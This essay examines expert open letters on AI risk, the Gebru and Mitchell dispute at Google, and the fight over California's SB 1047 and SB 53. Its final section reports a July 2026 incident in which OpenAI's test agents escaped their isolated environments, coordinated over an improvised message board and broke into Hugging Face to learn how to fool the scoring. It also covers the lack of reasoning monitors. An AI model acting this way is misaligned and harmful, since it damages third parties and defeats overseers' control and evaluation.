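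None of the three company heads signed the superintelligence statement, which asked for something more definite. Even its supporters differed over what it meant. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, quotes Stuart Russell as denying that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He took it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The announcement also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as claiming that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on a poll in which 5% supported the current unregulated development. The rest did not all oppose a race, since only 64% thought that developers should wait until scientists agree superintelligence is safe.

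The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admires the wording, which let people sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene. The organisers also wrote of pacing rather than pausing, the term earlier campaigners had used, and did not spell out the worst dangers.

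Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause.

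People who disagree about the remedy can still have good reason to sign the same letter. The Center for AI Safety wanted to create common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing the employees' letter.

Suppose a company has 100 worried employees. Five would speak up alone, 20 would do so only if at least 20 colleagues did, and the other 75 only if at least 25 colleagues did. If each employee waits to see who speaks first, only five will speak. If an organiser collects names in private and publishes them all at once, all 100 can sign.

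A government can claim to have met a vague request by doing almost anything. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but did not propose any. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* expected the appeal to change little, though mainly because the American government opposed such agreements.

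### Two more specific requests

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is much longer than the letters and gives an argument. It starts from the fact that only thousands of people do frontier AI research. Once AI systems can do that work, a company can run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies could build better systems, which would do the research faster, and years of progress might take months.

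The researchers do not claim that this will happen. According to *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), they accept that scarce computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could prevent it. They argue for preparing now because there would be little time once it had started.

Chan and colleagues want auditors inside the companies and mandatory reports on how much of the research AI does. They also suggest a limit on how fast capabilities grow and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Their paper has 22 authors, according to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (최, 2026) in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. But the paper offers most of these measures as examples, so it does not commit Pachocki or Clark to any particular limit on their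 own companies.

The signatories of the October 2026 letter made a narrower request. They wanted laboratories to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, and they considered voluntary commitments insufficient. LeCun did not sign, and has blamed the recent incidents on poor engineering. But *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which is close to LeCun's view.

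### Why experts signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described.

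The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". His colleague Ricardo Baeza-Yates also signed, though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They all believed that AI was moving too fast and that experts should say so in public. Their worries ranged from misinformation and lost jobs to the concentration of power in a few companies.

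The letter's signatories hoped to reach different audiences. Some thought it would give companies an excuse to be cautious, since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Others were writing for politicians. The roboticist Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

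This was a university course paper and was not peer-reviewed. The people who replied may differ from those who didn't, and they gave their reasons after weeks of public criticism, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from the letter. Even so, Vardi's answer alone shows that an expert's signature can mean much less than it appears to. An outsider who counted each name as a vote for the letter's predictions would overestimate how many experts believed them.

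### What followed

No laboratory adopted the pause. Within days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had to explain that the institute wanted to pause only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not all AI research. Musk, the best-known signatory, had registered a new AI company that same month. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down a little, but admitted it was impossible to know.

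The extinction statement had a clearer documented effect. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain announced its Bletchley summit eight days after the statement appeared, but the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement. The White House had called in company heads at the beginning of May. The statement probably made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction in public, but they were already paying attention to AI.

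*Pacing the Frontier* quickly won support from the companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the American government and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. In September Amodei, who had signed the letter, published an essay on pacing. But OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face the week before the letter, and Altman linked his remarks about pacing to that attack. Nobody can therefore tell how much the letter added.

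Several of the employees who signed the letter could slow the work themselves. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Pachocki and Mark Chen direct research at OpenAI. They appealed to the government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. That is a fair reason not to stop unilaterally, but the companies should still work out in advance how they could all stop together. Schulman wrote in his comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing such arrangements before the government gets involved. The laboratories control the research and have the staff to do this, so appealing to the government does not end their responsibility.

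It is too soon to judge the October letter's effect, and some earlier events could be mistaken for responses to it. Two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. On the Friday before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

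### The dispute at Google

Some of the sharpest critics of these statements had warned about language models years before Hinton did. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a team at Google studying the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy. It also warned that their training text, collected from the internet, contained prejudice and abuse, and that there was too much of it to document properly. The paper argued that the models, like parrots, put together likely sequences of words without understanding them, but that readers would take the result for considered opinion.

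Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She offered to remove her own name if they told her who had reviewed the paper and met other conditions. If they would not, she proposed agreeing on a date for her to leave. She also sent colleagues an angry email about how the company treated women and minorities. On 2 December 2020, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

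Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Google could not meet Gebru's conditions and respected her decision to leave. Her colleagues answered that Google had often approved papers at short notice, and more than 2,000 employees signed a protest.

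In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Dean raised ordinary scientific objections, which authors usually address by adding a few paragraphs. Those objections were weak grounds for suppressing the paper, which an academic conference published in March 2021 after its own peer review. Google may have had better grounds for dismissing Mitchell, if its account of the documents is accurate. Either way, other employees had reason to conclude that criticising the company's main technology could put their jobs at risk.

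Two years later, the pause letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of the dangers of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Its authors objected in a reply on 31 March 2023 that the paper had argued against crediting the models with such intelligence. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking machine-made text and pictures so people can recognise them. But they accused its signatories of spreading fear and hype about an imaginary future while companies were already exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products did.

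### Hinton's answer

Hinton was a vice-president at Google throughout this dispute. When he left in May 2023, Mitchell told the Associated Press that she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power, especially after Gebru's departure. In the agency's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, she called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography "to worry about something farther off".

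CNN asked Hinton that week whether he should have supported Gebru. He replied that it was easier to speak after leaving a company, and that her concerns were different from his and not as existentially serious as machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had organised protests at Google before leaving in 2019. She told Fast Company that she was disappointed to see Hinton seek redemption late in life, after failing to support people who had taken real risks much earlier in their careers. She also found it stunning that he did not count harms to people who already suffer discrimination as existential.

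Hinton later told Rolling Stone that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent attention, but that being replaced by more intelligent machines was a greater threat to humanity. That ranking is reasonable for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% or more. It doesn't explain his silence in 2020, though, because he then thought superintelligence was decades away. He also had more influence inside Google than almost any other scientist there.

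He was right that it is easier to speak after leaving, but Gebru and Mitchell had spoken while they still had jobs to lose. He could have defended his two colleagues without sharing their opinions about language models. The power to act is the ground for responsibility that applies most directly here, because a founder might have used his reputation to change one company's pending decision, which is easier than changing government policy.

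Hinton also had money in the industry he was warning about. He told the Associated Press that he would keep his investment in Cohere, which builds language models, because the models had many helpful uses in fields such as medicine. Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere and co-invented the Transformer, thought that talk of AI starting a nuclear war harmed practical efforts to make policy.

### Credit for those who already have it

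In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a pattern that helps explain Whittaker's anger. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he found that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Laureates told Zuckerman that readers credited them even with work that junior colleagues had largely done. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that everyone who has will receive more. He later admitted that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's material that she should have been his co-author. In 1993 the historian Margaret Rossiter named the habit of crediting men with women's discoveries the Matilda effect.

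Merton thought the effect was unfair to individuals but useful to science, because scientists can't read everything and a well-known name helps them notice an important result. The same applies to warnings. When Hinton said in 2023 that fake pictures and text would leave people unable to tell what was true, he alerted far more people to the danger of convincing machine-made text than the *Stochastic Parrots* paper had. That helped the public, even if it was unfair to Gebru and her colleagues.

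The effect doesn't explain why Hinton's main warning overshadowed those from Gebru's group, because they were about different things. The group thinks his fear of superintelligence is part of the hype. In the case of superintelligence, fame has taken credit away from people such as Russell, who argued that it was dangerous before Hinton accepted the argument. A famous scientist can easily correct some of this unfairness by naming the people who gave a warning first.

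### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

More generally, critics argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already doing. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute asked whose needs came first in the discussion of risk, since present harms fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

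*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the extra investment reduces attention to present harms. Hype and investment did increase, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that increase and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would still have to show that the extra investment reduced attention to present harms. The paper takes another version more seriously, in which technology executives use their place in the debate to argue that they should regulate themselves.

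The best experimental test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

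People who read about catastrophe became more inclined to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In every group of the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, since some would appear true by chance. After the correction, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so a real drop of 0.42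 in that sample is unlikely.

The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both dangers at once. But the control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an article about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions only once, right after people had read a few headlines. They did not study how ministers divide their time or how foundations divide their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle whether institutions are distracted.

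The critics have a stronger case about institutions, whose time and money are limited. In 2026, for example, Bengio's international report for governments dropped bias and privacy from its scope, although a United Nations panel was to cover them instead.

Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have a practical interest in the result. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have their own reason to talk about the harms that Gebru and Mitchell described.

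### Do experts' names change minds?

Hoes and Gilardi used headlines to test the effect of a message, not the fame of the people behind it. Experiments on other topics suggest that expert endorsement can work, within limits. In a 2022 Czech study by Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues, most people thought that only about half of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, though a survey had found that about 90% did. Telling people the survey result raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the effect lasted for months.

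Endorsements can also reduce trust in the endorser. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 American election. In a 2021 experiment with 4,260 Americans, the economist Floyd Zhang showed some of them a message about the endorsement. Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read what it published about COVID-19. The message had little effect on participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

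The Czech message worked by correcting a mistake about what most doctors believed. An open letter cannot do that, because it lists only the people who signed, and 400 names could come from a large majority of AI researchers or a small minority. A survey with a high response rate would be more like the Czech message. Zhang's result suggests that when scientists sign a political demand, people who reject it may also stop trusting them about the technology.

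## California's SB 1047: scientific reputations on both sides of a bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters. Both houses of the California legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Unlike most of the open letters, the bill contained detailed rules, so scientists who supported or opposed it were taking a position on those rules.

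### Which models, and which duties

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average market prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June.

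Developers of such models had to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person. Harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere did not count.

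Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol, leaving out trade secrets if necessary. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

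### Who would have been liable

The Attorney General could have sued a developer who broke these rules. Civil penalties would have applied only if the violation caused injury, damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeated violation. A developer who had spent $100 million on that computing power would have risked $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus any damages. A court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies that had built similar models to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

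The bill defined a developer as whoever did the initial training of a covered model. It would have placed no duties on Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for their early research, or on anyone who invented a new method and left others to apply it on a large scale. The duties would have fallen on those who could test a model and withhold it. This was a practical response to the problem of many hands because it made one identifiable party responsible for the model.

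Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on extra data, made responsibility harder to assign. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In June, committee staff had pointed out a problem with an earlier version of this rule. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the training that would make them responsible for it. The original developer remained responsible for any fine-tuned version below the threshold, and the staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of changes.

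### The names on each side

On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues told Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that the bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They described themselves as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", which fits Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell better than the fourth signatory, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor.

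Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had attacked the bill in *Fortune* the day before. She also helped to start the current era of AI by leading the team that built ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which Hinton's students had their success in 2012. She accepts that this work brings duties, and at a joint event with Hinton in 2023 she spoke of feeling "a sense of urgency of responsibility", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk*.

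Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, also opposed the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it too.

### What they disagreed about

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that fear of liability for misuse would make developers "pull back and act defensively". She was especially concerned about beginners and small companies. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, told Li in an open letter that her account of the liability rules did not match his understanding of the bill.

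Bengio was right about who had direct duties, but small companies also build on the models that large ones release. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), California Democrats in Congress, added that if only a few big firms had to comply, those firms might learn to influence the regulator and protect their position.

Li's most quoted objection concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. She wrote that the bill required a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. She misread the requirement. Committee staff had explained in June that it covered only models the developer controlled, and a developer does not control a copy on someone else's computer.

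Opponents had a better argument about open models. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so a duty to prevent later misuse is much harder to meet for an open model than for a closed one. Lofgren and Eshoo expected the bill to push developers towards closed models, which outsiders find harder to examine. Ng told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that this would make AI less safe.

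Bengio accepted that developers of very advanced open models would have serious work to do, and he thought they should. His example was an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could withdraw the model. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide for everyone how much risk an open release may carry.

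Ng also argued that laws should regulate harmful applications, not the underlying technology, and LeCun took a similar view. This approach works well for software that sorts résumés, because the danger depends on how an employer uses it. It works less well if thieves steal a model's weights or an agent does something nobody requested, because the harm may occur before anyone has chosen an application.

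Li later suggested a compromise at a conference in August 2026, where she pointed out that nuclear physicists publish openly while governments tightly control uranium (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). SB 1047 was closer to this arrangement than her article implied, since it did not restrict scientific papers and applied only to very large training runs. Model weights are the difficult case because people can copy them as easily as a paper and use them immediately.

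She also worried about universities, where students learn by studying open models. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but feared that more public funding would bring them under the bill. Wiener had included a public computing cluster for academic researchers in the bill, but it depended on the legislature later funding it. Over 70 academics supported the bill, according to its sponsors' statement in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Researchers from several University of California campuses signed a statement against it, according to Publicnow, but neither list shows what most academics thought.

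The two sides also disagreed about how much evidence a law needs. Trade associations told Newsom in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the harms were "entirely theoretical". They cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot acquire new skills independently. That research was mostly irrelevant, since a terrorist could misuse a model that never learned anything by itself.

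Lofgren and Eshoo made the more careful objection that the standards and tests on which the bill relied were still badly underdeveloped. They cited testimony to Congress by Emily Bender, co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, and proposed controlling the physical tools for making weapons instead. Bengio and colleagues admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them probable and serious enough to justify testing. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument overlooks the cost of audits, which companies would have to pay even if no disaster ever happened.

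### Interests on both sides

Li had founded a company, World Labs, that had raised $230 million by the time of the veto (Fortune, 2024). The note about her beneath her article did not mention the company. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that World Labs' backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Li presented herself as a defender of universities and small companies, said she was not against regulation, and offered to help Wiener write a better law. She may have been sincere, but readers should have known about the company. Ng invests in AI start-ups, and Meta, LeCun's employer, released open models and opposed the bill.

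The supporters had interests too. *Fortune* disclosed beneath Bengio's article that Wiener's office had helped arrange it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might have gained customers from the bill. When critics raised this in July 2024, he said he would give up his stake and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Hinton's investment in Cohere, if anything, gave him a reason to oppose the bill.

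Buntz reports that in 2026 Ng accused leading laboratories of spreading fear to obtain laws against open models. That accusation does not fit SB 1047 well, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill.

### From the committee to the governor's desk

The Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before any of the August letters. For the June hearing, committee staff quoted the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement, and described Hinton and Bengio as Turing Award winners and "godfathers" of modern AI. The earlier statements therefore reached legislators as part of an official argument for the bill.

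In August Wiener accepted amendments to the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the sponsors, explained the changes. The amendments removed a proposed state division for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges. They limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". They introduced the $10 million minimum for fine-tuners, and made clear that a developer would be responsible for someone else's misuse only if its model had materially enabled the harm.

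Wiener said the changes met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. The new minimum also addressed Li's worry about small developers. Calvin credits discussions with companies, academics and open-source programmers, but does not mention Li's article.

Li's influence is easier to trace in Congress. *Fortune* had described her as "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, repeated the phrase the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, used the phrase in a statement opposing the bill, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces. She referred readers to Li as California's top AI academic. Eight other House Democrats from California had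 written to Newsom the day before, and Lovely says they too cited Li's article prominently.

The legislature passed the bill anyway. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and the Senate approved the amended text 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the bill had become weaker. On 9 September, Hinton joined employees of leading AI companies in urging Newsom to sign, Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

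### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) named no scientist on either side. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he thought a law covering only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI could do.

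Newsom's point about small models has some merit. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million cost minimum, so the bill would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. That is a better reason to extend the law than to have none. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger TheZvi found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's demand for safety protocols, which were the bill's main requirement.

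Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener's office also quoted him as saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. Their involvement could not settle the debate, because other leading AI experts had opposed the bill.

### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he was working with Li and other researchers on new safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This gave Li, the bill's best-known scientific critic, an official part in deciding what should replace it. She led an expert group with Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

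In its final report, published in June 2025, the group, which Li helped to lead, warned that companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the passage with approval. In August 2024, Bengio and colleagues had predicted that the need for the bill would become more evident within a year. The report provided some evidence of that need, though the evidence concerned what models could do, not any catastrophe they had caused.

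Wiener revised another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Expert report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and test results | Publish a protocol; record tests | Publish more about safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework and reports on new models |
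| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | Independent assessment, with legal protection for outside testers | No compulsory audit; no such protection |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protection | Protection | Protection for employees who work on serious risks |
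| Who has the main duties | Developers above thresholds for computing power and cost | Combine computing power with other measures | Developers above thresholds for computing power and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | No figure | $1 million per violation |

Most of the recommendations on disclosure, incident reports and employees became law, but compulsory independent checks did not. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require companies to be able to shut a model down or ban them from releasing an unreasonably dangerous one. It mainly requires them to disclose their safety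 plans and follow them.

### What the reputations changed

Committee staff cited Hinton and Bengio, Pelosi cited Li, Newsom appointed Li, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the report by Li's group, but the documents do not show that Li caused the veto. Newsom's complaint about the threshold resembles Li's, but Ng and others also wanted to regulate uses instead of models. Lofgren, praising the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), recalled that she had asked in her own letters for rules based on empirical data. Newsom may have chosen Li because he already agreed with Li's views.

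Industry lobbying is at least as good an explanation. Technology companies campaigned hard against the bill, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days before the veto, he told a software conference that the bill might have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. State politics may also have played a part. Fortune noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress, which could explain some of her hostility, but nobody has produced evidence that it did, or that it influenced Newsom.

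Eminent scientists disagreed about SB 1047, so a politician could cite a famous name for either decision, as the American government could in 1945. SB 53 is a better test of what expertise can achieve by itself, because Newsom chose the experts and they agreed on a report. Legislators adopted much of their advice but dropped the audits when opponents objected. Expert backing helped most with measures companies could accept, many of which the large laboratories had already promised to take. Li probably did more to change the law through the report than through her article, and California enacted several of the duties in the bill she had opposed.

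## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what laboratories and governments answer for

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. It intended the agents to work separately, in closed environments without internet access. Without being asked to, hundreds of them got out, shared what they had learned, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into accounts at other companies and into part of OpenAI's own network.

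The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But it had actually happened, while most arguments about responsibility for AI concern harms that may never happen. Outsiders could ask particular people about decisions they had made.

### Seven weeks of warnings

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Yet OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs of trouble in May. The dates below come from Axios, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

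| Date | Event | What OpenAI understood |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody grasps the wider danger |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity, which staff trace to the message board | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation and then rebuilds the affected software | The leaders of the response do not know about the message board, and testing resumes |
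| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads to a new investigation | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly | It believes the agents wanted the answers to the test |

OpenAI learned of its role in the attack partly by luck. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk by OpenAI's staff, that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had.

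In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack but was wrong about why the agents attacked. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, later found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include the check they were trying to get past. OpenAI's mistake was probably honest, but it shows why the company responsible for an accident should not be the only one to explain it.

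### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. In the technical report it released the same day, it said only that the signals could have done so, which describes a missed opportunity rather than a fault.

OpenAI's most damaging admission was that it had not used its monitoring software on these hacking tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour, and OpenAI was already using it on much of its training. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It has improved its monitors since the attack, so the version it had in July might have done less well.

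OpenAI had also removed the safeguards it builds into its public products. It had a good reason to remove some of them, since an evaluator cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which does not make a model less capable. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems.

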